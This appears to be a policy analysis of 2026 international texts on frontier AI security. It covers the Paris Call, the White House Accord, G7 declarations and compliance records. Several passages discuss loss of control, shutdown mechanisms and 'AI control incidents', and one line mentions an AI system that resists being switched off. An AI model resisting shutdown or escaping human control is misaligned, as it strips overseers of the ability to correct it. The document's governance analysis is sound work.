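Stanciuc doesn't say why the United States is absent, and the published lists give no reason for the absence of Germany, Italy and the EU. An earlier, similar appeal makes it harder to treat a missing signature as opposition. On 21 September the office of Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, issued a call to keep the most advanced AI under human direction and control. This is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris signatories cite.

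Leaders of more than 20 countries joined Stubb, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. They asked for more openness from companies, safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations. They also proposed examining an international oversight mechanism that would define common standards and encourage governments to share information about incidents.

| G7 participant | Finnish call, by 23 September | Paris Call, by 10 November |
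|---|---|---|
| Canada | Joined | Signed |
| France | Did not join | Signed |
| Germany | Joined | Not listed |
| Italy | Not mentioned in the report | Not listed |
| Japan | Did not join | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Did not join | Signed |
| United States | Did not join | Not listed |
| European Union | Commission president joined | Not listed |

*Sources: Le Monde Informatique; Government.nl*

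Germany had therefore already supported safety testing and human control of frontier models seven weeks before the Paris meeting. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that Germany has also agreed that its new AI safety institute will cooperate with the French one. This doesn't explain why Germany did not sign the Call, but the missing signature doesn't mean that Berlin rejects the Call's aims. Le Monde Informatique warned against the same inference about France in September, when France was conspicuously absent.

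Companies from both missing EU countries did sign. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States had its own arrangement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is also a set of voluntary commitments.

Its title is easy to misread because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the administration's term but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

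On 3 December the White House set out the next steps. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These dates are the Accord's main advantage over the Call. In January anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas the Paris signatories set no deadlines. The order of the Accord's steps is a little odd, since the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The steps that Reuters reports concern how companies organise themselves, while the Call extends to relations between governments, with plans for shared tests, alerts and clearer rules on damage across borders.

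Only Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Call and accepted dated steps in Washington. Google and Meta accepted dated steps in Washington but did not sign the Call. They have not refused all outside scrutiny, but the French and British governments have no promise from either company under the Call.

### Praise and criticism

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call "lacks teeth", according to Stanciuc, who also notes that it contains no shared risk limits, such as a rule against releasing a model able to guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. The text supports this criticism, since it has no penalties and the companies promised to build shutdown mechanisms without agreeing on any danger that would require them to use one.

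A defender of the Call could reasonably argue that the tests should be agreed first, because common limits need common measurements. But in the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. In Paris they could have promised to bring those thresholds closer together.

Some safety specialists supported the Call anyway. The Prime Minister of Canada lists four civil society endorsers: LawZero (the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign policy institute). Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control, a risk the Call names. An endorsement is only mild praise, though, because an organisation may sign a weak text in the hope of influencing a stronger one.

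The strongest argument for the soft wording is that it attracted signatures. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a declaration on loss of control that the US government did not sign, and stricter terms might have driven them away. But Google and Meta still did not sign, so France had to accept weak terms without getting all the leading American developers.

Britain wants to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027, when it is due to chair the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call in Paris. An agreement that included them would cover far more of the world's frontier developers than the Call does, but Britain may have to give up some of the language on loss of control to get it.

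## How the wording differs from text to text

The table compares the five texts in date order. The G7 digital ministers agreed the first in May (G7, 2026), and later texts repeat parts of it almost word for word.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Kind of text | Risks named | People named as the danger | Promise | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May declaration | G7 digital ministers | Joint declaration | Design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, misuse | "Malicious actors" | Start discussions on comparing risk assessments | French presidency, with the OECD and the evaluation network |
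| Évian statement | G7 leaders | Joint leaders' statement | Risks of AI in general, including in finance | None | Further discussion, more information sharing | Finance ministers, central banks, Cyber Expert Group |
| October statement | France, as chair | Chair's statement | Cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour leading to loss of control, misuse | Malicious actors | Nothing firm; a high-level group is one option | Existing G7 channels and international bodies |
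| Paris Call | Nine states, four of them in the G7, and nine companies | Voluntary declaration outside the G7 | Misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control, removal of safeguards | None | Common evaluation framework, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels | Governments, researchers and developers |
| November declaration | G7 foreign ministers and the EU's High Representative | Joint declaration | Misuse | State and non-state actors | Continued discussion | Hiroshima AI Process and other channels |

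*Sources: G7; G7 leaders' statement; 春夏冬; Government.nl; 日本時事新聞*

The October and November rows are based on Japanese translations, which are more reliable for the subjects covered than for the exact verbs used. The Paris Call is easy to mistake for a G7 text because the Prime Minister of Canada published it as a "joint declaration", the term the G7 uses for its own agreed texts.

### Borrowed sentences

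France's October statement begins much like the May declaration. According to both, the rapid advance of AI across critical areas can bring "transformative opportunities" in productivity, public services, science and healthcare. The clause on misuse also has two parts in both texts, first on malicious cyber activities and then on chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

The Paris Call repeats a point France made as chair in October, that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that their opportunities and risks are therefore inherently global. The Call's English text on Government.nl uses the same three nouns in the same order. The October sentence gave only the French presidency's view, but eight other governments and nine companies also signed the Call on 9 November.

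Reused wording is weak evidence of what ministers were thinking at the time, because officials may have copied a passage that nobody had complained about. A change to an otherwise copied sentence is stronger evidence, because somebody must have decided to make it.

The most important change of that kind concerns faulty systems. In May the ministers gave "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as examples of sources of risk. In October France kept the cybersecurity problems but replaced design flaws with unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. An engineer can usually trace a design flaw in ordinary software to a decision or a line of code. Developers train a frontier model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it can do something nobody intended without anyone being able to find the fault.

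The subject had also narrowed. The May sentence covers all AI, including products such as hospital appointment software, where nobody expects a loss of control. The October statement covers only frontier models, so some of the difference may come from the change of subject and not from any new worry among the ministers. The change of subject can't explain all of it, because the foreign ministers also wrote about frontier models in November, and 日本時事新聞 reports nothing about loss of control.

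### "Secure" AI and "safe" children

In May the G7 digital ministers called AI "secure" but never "safe". Their usual phrase was "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". They used "safe" and "safety" only in the parts about children, where they wanted a "safe and secure digital space". The distinction looks deliberate. At the October meeting, according to 春夏冬, the Japanese minister Hisayuki Fujii still used an older G7 formula, AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy.

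The ministers counted design flaws under "secure" AI, so they had not narrowed their concern to attackers. The title of France's October statement refers to the security of frontier models (the Japanese ministry uses the English loanword), and the statement also includes loss of control. The same ministries discussed "security" twice in five months and named different dangers each time.

The Paris Call used both "safety" and "security". Its signatories wanted compliance with "rigorous safety standards" and incentives for developers to put "safety and security" first from the design phase. The foreign ministers' heading in November was "frontier models". The phrase about security in AI governance comes from Haberler, so the heading is not evidence of a shift from safety to security.

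American reluctance could explain why "safety" is missing from the AI part of the May text, which needed US agreement. It explains the October statement less well, because France issued that in its own name and could have put "safety" in the title. France probably chose "security" because it was continuing the work on "secure AI" from May. The British government seems to have treated the two words as interchangeable, since it lists the topic of the May G7 declaration as "AI safety".

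### Three kinds of weapon in May, five in November

The lists of weapons are the best test of the rival explanations because they are specific and the United States agreed to both. In May, the digital ministers named chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. 日本時事新聞 reports that in November the foreign ministers added nuclear and explosive capabilities, and warned that state and non-state actors could use frontier models to acquire or strengthen all five.

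Quotations of the November list should come from the official English, since a translation back from Japanese will not recover the exact words. But the list itself is probably right, because its five items follow the order of the standard English abbreviation, CBRNE, which an editor would be unlikely to reproduce by accident. The same newspaper printed only three categories in October, when it covered the digital ministers' meeting, so it did not always list all five. Editors shortening a passage also tend to drop items from a list, not add them.

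The exact verbs are less certain. "Acquire or strengthen" could translate several English phrases, and the original may link state actors more closely to some of the dangers than to others. The argument that follows depends only on the ministers having mentioned nuclear weapons, explosives and state actors somewhere in the passage.

Saving space is a poor explanation for the digital ministers' shorter list in May, since the passage with the longer list is the shorter one. It uses "CBRNE", which takes up less room than the three adjectives the digital ministers wrote out. The Paris Call uses a similar abbreviation, "CBRN", which would have saved the May drafters space and included nuclear weapons. They seem to have chosen their three categories on purpose.

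An American objection doesn't explain the omission of nuclear weapons well either. The United States agreed to a list without them in May and to one that included them in November. France also left them out in October, when it did not need American approval for each phrase. The United States could have objected in May and relented by November, with France copying the May list in between, but nothing in the texts points to this.

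A change of policy is harder to rule out. Governments may have become more worried over the summer about AI models helping with nuclear weapons, and the October list would not show this if officials had copied the list from May. But governments that had changed their minds about something so serious would normally want others to notice, and as far as the Japanese summary shows, the foreign ministers did not present nuclear weapons as a new concern.

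The habits of different ministries explain more of the difference. Foreign ministers regularly deal with nuclear programmes. In the official English of the same declaration, the G7 ministers insisted that Iran must never be allowed to "develop or acquire a nuclear weapon" and urged it to stop supporting "nonstate armed groups". They were therefore used to writing about acquisition, nuclear weapons and non-state armed groups, and had done so many headings before they reached AI. Digital ministers deal mainly with companies and users, and "malicious actors", which does not exclude states, was precise enough for them.

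The additions also fit together. Making a nuclear weapon takes highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model cannot supply and hardly anyone except a state can produce. Ministers could reasonably leave nuclear weapons out if they were thinking mainly of criminals, but not if they were thinking of hostile governments. Explosives are at the other end of the range, since one person can make a bomb. Ministry habits are a weaker explanation for the mention of explosives, because French digital officials had included them in their press kit for the May meeting.

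The longer list therefore doesn't show that the G7 had learned something alarming about AI and nuclear weapons. The mention of states is more useful, because a diplomat can now cite a joint text in which all the members accepted that governments, as well as criminals, may misuse frontier models.

### Loss of control in two texts out of five

Only France's October statement and the Paris Call mention loss of control. The October statement describes it as a possible result of unintended behaviour. The Paris Call traces it to growing autonomy and misalignment, and lists measures to address it, such as shutdown mechanisms and sharing information about "AI control incidents".

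Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Call on the day the G7 foreign ministers' meeting began, and their foreign ministers then agreed to the joint declaration. If the November passage does leave out loss of control, the reason cannot be that these four governments thought the danger was imaginary. They either did not ask for it to be included in the joint text or asked without success.

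Haberler's summary gives a slight reason to doubt the omission. In it, the ministers noted that AI technologies carry risks, and then that malicious actors could use them. The first point could reflect a separate sentence about the systems themselves, but more likely it just introduces the warning about misuse.

The need for American consent is the explanation that best fits the pattern. The May, Évian and November texts all required it, and as far as the accounts show, none of them mentions loss of control. France could issue the October statement, and the signatories could adopt the Call, without American approval of each phrase. The May and October texts are the most useful to compare because the same ministries took part both times, so differences between ministries' habits cannot account for the change.

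Between those dates, however, the subject also narrowed to frontier models, and ministers could have grown more worried over the five months. The pattern does not point only to the United States, because Germany, Italy and the EU did not sign the Call either. Germany and the president of the European Commission are unlikely to have objected, since they had supported a Finnish call in September for human control of frontier AI, but Italy could have. France also hosted both meetings that produced wording on loss of control, so the phrase may have more to do with French drafting than with the absence of the United States.

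The November passage covers only misuse. Either the need for American consent or the habits of foreign ministries would be enough to explain this, and it is not possible to tell from the texts which one did. Shortness is a much weaker explanation, because "loss of control" would have added only three words, and the ministers listed five kinds of weapon.

### Adoption without an American signature

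The digital ministers' "pro-innovation approach" in May could look like a concession to secure American agreement. The Paris Call is a good test of that interpretation because the US government did not sign it.

The signatories say they want "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They expect independent evaluation to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI", and they mention research and innovation several times. The governments of Britain, Canada, France and Japan accepted this commercial wording when they had no American official to satisfy, so similar wording in a G7 text is not by itself evidence of pressure from Washington. American companies did sign, however, and may have wanted it.

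The emphasis still differs. In May, adoption was one purpose of making risk assessments comparable. In the Call, evaluation is meant to reduce dangerous misuse and loss of control, and wider adoption is a further benefit. A government choosing between a thorough test and a quick release would find more support for the test in the Call than in the May text.

### Who has to act

The May declaration uses "actors" for malicious parties. The Paris Call uses the word for everyone who shares responsibility, stating that "No actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone. It mentions "dangerous misuse" but not who might be behind it. The Call therefore treats states as partners, while the November declaration treats them as possible attackers. Both descriptions can be true, since states differ, but they lead to different work. Partners can exchange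 test results, whereas a government that expects an attack will be careful about who sees them.

The texts differ over companies' duties mostly because nine companies signed the Call. They could promise to disclose risks and build shutdown mechanisms, which no minister could have promised for them. The G7 ministers could still have made requests of companies, as they did in 2023 when they called on developers to commit to the Hiroshima code of conduct. The May 2026 section on secure AI contains no direct request to companies, although at several hundred words it had room for one. In October the ministers came slightly closer to a request when they discussed measures that developers could take before and after release.

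Officials mostly gave the work to people they already dealt with. At Évian, the leaders wrote about growth and turned to finance ministers and central banks. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) summarises their aim as sharing information among financial regulators, banks and technology companies. The digital ministers turned to the OECD and the evaluation network.

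The foreign ministers are an exception. In October, France listed the Ise-Shima Cyber Group as part of the foreign ministers' track, but in November 日本時事新聞 reports only the Hiroshima AI Process by name. The ministers may have meant to include the Ise-Shima group among the other channels. If they didn't, ministry habits don't explain the choice, and they most likely named the Hiroshima process because every member already supported it.

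In May the G7 digital ministers valued that process's reporting framework for companies, while the foreign ministers treated the process as a place for governments to keep talking. Companies can file reports without any government discussing them, so more company reports would not show that the foreign ministers had kept their promise.

### Discussing and committing

The main verb in the G7 texts hardly changed between May and November. In May the digital ministers said they would "initiate discussions", and in June the leaders asked finance officials to "further discuss" AI. In October the digital ministers discussed measures and explored options, and in November the foreign ministers promised to continue discussions. News summaries can use stronger verbs. MLex, for example, wrote that finance ministers would be "tasked with examining" the opportunities and risks.

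The Paris Call uses the verb "commit" nine times, counting "are committed to". Many of those promises are heavily qualified, but they go beyond anything the G7 agreed on frontier models. On testing, for instance, the digital ministers wanted to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", which are methods, while the Call's signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. A government could compare two developers' methods without learning how either model had behaved in tests.

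The leaders, the digital ministers and the foreign ministers all used the weaker verb in the G7 texts, so ministry habits don't explain it. Brevity doesn't explain it either, since it takes no more words to say that something was decided than that it was discussed. The digital ministers used the stronger word on other subjects in the same May declaration, where they were "committed to ensuring the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector", but they made no such commitment on misuse or testing.

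A joint declaration has to be acceptable to even its most reluctant party, whereas a government that disliked the Call could decline to sign it. The Call's firmer verbs therefore partly reflect who chose to take part, and the texts do not show whether the United States or another member kept the G7 from going further than "discuss". Washington does not object to firm promises on AI as such, since it obtained promises with specific dates from six companies under its own Accord. It may object to making them through an international group, but only a record of the negotiations could confirm that.

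## What has come of G7 promises on AI

G7 governments have a good record on the few AI promises that the G7 Research Group has checked. Those promises were about subjects such as retraining workers and helping small firms. None was about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, so the record provides little evidence about whether weak wording on security leads to action.

### How the Research Group keeps score

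Each year the group's volunteers pick about 20 of the promises made at a leaders' summit and follow them until shortly before the next summit, using public documents and news reports. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group then converts the scores to percentages, with 0 becoming 50%. A member that only partly kept every promise would therefore score 50%, so an average of 80% doesn't mean that governments kept four promises out of five.

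The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which the analysts use, does not count sentences as commitments if members "note", "welcome" or "emphasize" something, or report that they "discussed" it. It does count promises to "continue to" do something, on the assumption that an effort may lapse if nobody renews it. The foreign ministers' undertaking in November to continue discussions on AI would therefore probably qualify, but only as "low binding", the label for promises to do no more than before. The analysts may never score it, because the annual reports draw on leaders' texts, not ministers'.

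The threshold for full marks can be modest. In 2024 the G7 leaders promised to try to make AI promote inclusion and equal opportunity in employment. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required at least four "strong actions" for full marks, such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or setting up retraining programmes. Attending a meeting counted as a weak action. The report scored governments on what they did and did not require evidence that any worker had found a better job.

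### Seven scores on AI

In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025), who directs the Research Group, counted 57 commitments on AI that G7 leaders made between 2018 and 2024. He had compliance scores for four of them, which averaged 92%, compared with 78% for commitments on all subjects since the G7 began. He concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits.

Four promises are little evidence for that. The group scored compliance at 75% for retraining workers (2018), 100% for sharing research on AI (2019), 94% for rallying partners around a "human centric approach" (2021) and 100% for telling ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year (2023). The last promise required ministers to start a series of talks, which they could do without the help of any company or parliament. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024)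 does not include it among the 20 promises assessed for that summit, so its score must come from a separate assessment.

Three more scores are now available, two of them from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The three scores bring the average for all seven promises to about 91%.

| Member | AI and equal opportunity at work (2024) | AI for small firms (2025) | AI in energy systems (2025) |
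|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Full | Full | Full |
| France | Partial | Full | Full |
| Germany | Full | Full | Full |
| Italy | Full | Full | Full |
| Japan | Full | Partial | Partial |
| United Kingdom | Full | Full | Partial |
| United States | Full | Partial | Full |
| European Union | Full | Full | Full |
| Average | 94% | 88% | 88% |

*Sources: Rudolph and MacKellar; van Nieuwstadt and Goheen*

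The two promises from 2025 scored above that summit's overall average of 80%, which was the lowest since 2019. Three promises are too few to rank governments on. Italy has full marks on all three, but it comes last in Scott's article *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, which covers 22 promises on digital subjects. Italy scores 51% there, compared with 71% for Japan, 76% each for France, Germany and the United States, 86% for Canada, 88% for the EU and 90% for the United Kingdom. The average is 74%, slightly below the G7's usual level.

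The closest test of the G7's promises on security is a 2024 commitment to counter malicious cyber activity by states and criminals, including by coordinating how governments attribute attacks. All eight members received full marks for compliance. They already had cybersecurity agencies and years of experience attributing attacks to foreign governments, but few of their officials have dealt with an AI system that resists being switched off.

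Analysts have also had fewer promises about AI risk to choose from. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments from the 2018 summit at Charlevoix, Canada, dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI did.

### What a high score leaves out

A government can score well for something it would have done anyway. Under the manual, compliance should involve deliberate effort, but a government that fulfils a promise by chance could also be complying. *The G7 Leaders' 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity* (Brown 2025) examines whether members' actions match the leaders' statement, and mentions AI laws in Italy and Japan. Those laws may fit the promises well, but did not result from them. Japan's parliament passed its law in May 2025, several weeks before the leaders agreed the statement, and the Italian bill dates from 2024.

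Easy promises count as much as hard ones in the average compliance score. To correct for this, the Global Governance Program has tried halving the scores for unambitious promises, which cut the interim average for the 2025 summit from 75% to 61%. The halving also accounts for most of what the manual presents as a paradox, that ambitious promises reached 78% compliance and unambitious ones only 35%. The eight unambitious promises must have averaged about 70% before the adjustment, since the overall average was 75%. The ambitious ones still did slightly better, but a difference this small is weak evidence of a paradox in a sample of 20.

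Elections can also affect whether a country keeps its promises. The United States' score on the promises from the 2024 summit fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, four months after Donald Trump returned to office. It lost marks on subjects including climate, clean energy, food security and health, but kept full marks on AI at work and on cybersecurity. This is a mildly encouraging sign that G7 work on AI security could survive a change of government.

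The scores also leave out companies. The manual calls their response to a G7 promise "second-order compliance" and treats it separately from what governments do. This is a serious gap for AI, because companies build the models and run most of the tests.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

The best available evidence on companies is the set of answers they give under the Hiroshima reporting framework.

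The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Its staff verify that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A company that completes the process can appear on a public list under the Hiroshima brand, but the OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes. A developer could therefore appear on the list after reporting that only 20 employees can copy its most capable model, even if the real number were 2,000.

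Participation has grown slowly. At the launch in February 2025, 13 companies had pledged to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Seven were Japanese, and the rest were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The OECD had published 19 reports by April 2025. The total was 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The latest figure, as of 2 October 2026, is 31 under the revised framework.

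Google and Anthropic took part in the first round but were not on the list of organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to complete the revised version. They may not have decided whether to report again. Meta has more clearly stayed out, since it is on neither list of pledges. xAI, the developer of Grok, is also missing from the 2025 list. Because the code is voluntary, G7 governments can do little more than ask companies to take part.

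The OECD's analysis of the first round was favourable. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), it found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. Perset and Fialho Esposito, who wrote the analysis, called its insights preliminary and based them on 20 organisations.

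Those organisations had volunteered, and they described their own work. Companies with poor security have good reason to stay away, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. The analysis is useful for learning what careful companies say they do, but it is much weaker evidence that their systems have become safer. It is weaker still as evidence that the G7 made them safer, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had safety policies before the framework existed.

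Writing a report may still help a company internally, as participants told the organisers it had, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is plausible, because an employee who has to explain who handles serious incidents at night may find that nobody is assigned to do so. The OECD encourages companies to update their reports every year, and a second report would at least let outsiders see what a company had changed or stopped mentioning.

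Before the Évian summit, Scott suggested that leaders seek to "mandate interoperable reporting frameworks" for high-risk AI. The framework the OECD launched in May remained voluntary.

### Stolen weights and loss of control

Critics say that the G7 avoids the hardest security questions. Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at the research organisation RAND Europe, made this case in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* after the 2025 summit. They argued that the leaders had concentrated on growth and adoption and largely left out the theft of model weights, attacks on data centres, AI help with weapons, and loss of control over AI.

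Theft of model weights deserves more attention than it gets, because screening customers does not stop an intelligence service that already has the weights. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, voluntary guidance for companies issued in 2023, suggests securing the weights. But in May 2026 the digital ministers referred only to "cybersecurity vulnerabilities", which could mean stolen weights or a much smaller problem, such as a weak chatbot password.

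Shamir and Khullar thought four forms of cooperation were within easy reach, and by December 2026 the G7 had made uneven progress on them:

- **Joint research on testing models.** The digital ministers promised in May to start discussing how to make risk assessments comparable.
- **Coordinated disclosure by companies.** The OECD revised the Hiroshima questionnaire, but companies can still decline to answer it.
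- **Shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks.** France's October statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about incidents, without a procedure for doing it.
- **Export controls developed together.** The United States went the other way in June, when it cut off every ally from two Anthropic models without a joint decision.

Since 2025, the criticism has become less accurate on loss of control, because France named the danger in October and four G7 governments signed the Paris Call. It still applies to the texts all G7 members agreed on.

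Supporters of such promises often argue that shared wording leads to firmer agreements. French officials made a version of this argument in May, when they said that governments had to name the risks before they could deal with them together. The Hiroshima process supports this up to a point, since the 2023 code led to a questionnaire, published answers and a revised version. But the first questionnaire came more than a year after the code, and the next step, checking the answers, has not happened.

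The G7 has moved faster when leaders asked for a specific product. In June 2025 they told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year, and the ministers had one by 31 October. The leaders also said they intended to deliver a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI, and the G7 industry and digital ministers issued one on 9 December (G7, 2025). Governments then listed what they were doing about adoption, and Canada's entry includes $174 million over three years. Some of that money may already have been planned, but anyone can check whether Canada spends it.

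The 2018 Charlevoix summit is the best counterexample. The leaders made 24 commitments on AI there, most of them about risk, but only two over the next four summits. They returned to the subject in 2023, after ChatGPT had made generative AI famous, and wrote that they needed "to immediately take stock" of it. They would hardly have needed to start from scratch if the 2018 wording had prepared them for it. Agreed language can make a later deal easier to draft, but governments still need a reason to take up the subject again.

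By this standard, the 2026 security texts are weak. The foreign ministers warned about five kinds of weapon but did not ask anyone to produce a test, a report or a list of contacts by a given date, though setting one would have been easy.

### From Paris to the American presidency

It is unclear how far finance officials had got by early December 2026 with the discussions that the leaders requested at Évian. The leaders did not ask for a report, so the officials could have met several times without publishing anything. It is also unclear whether governments had taken up the high-level group that France suggested in October, or Barrot's call for coordination that includes foreign ministers.

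The digital ministers' promise from May has fared better. They said they would start discussions on comparing risk assessments during France's presidency, and after their October meeting, France can reasonably say that those discussions have begun. It is less clear whether the discussions have made any two assessments easier to compare.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, and little is known about its plans for AI. In December 2025 Kirton predicted that energy and technology, above all AI, would be central to the summit that Trump hosts, partly because Trump had chosen technology as one of three priorities for the G20, which the United States chairs in 2026. The forecast is sensible, but it predates the dispute over Anthropic's models and leaves unclear whether "technology" will mean security, exports of American AI or faster construction of data centres. Kirton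 describes the American approach as "innovation-first", with companies largely regulating themselves, which suggests the last two.

The previous American G7 presidency, in 2020, is no guide because the pandemic disrupted the calendar and the leaders made only five commitments on any subject, none of them on AI. Kirton notes that Trump was "fully on board" with the AI commitments at Charlevoix, so he may accept wording about risk. But he withdrew his support for that summit's main communiqué on Twitter hours after he left.

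If the Research Group follows its usual timetable, it will finish its first count of the Évian promises around the end of December and publish final scores shortly before the 2027 summit. If it scores the leaders' request to "further discuss" AI, a few well-attended meetings of finance officials could be enough for a high score.
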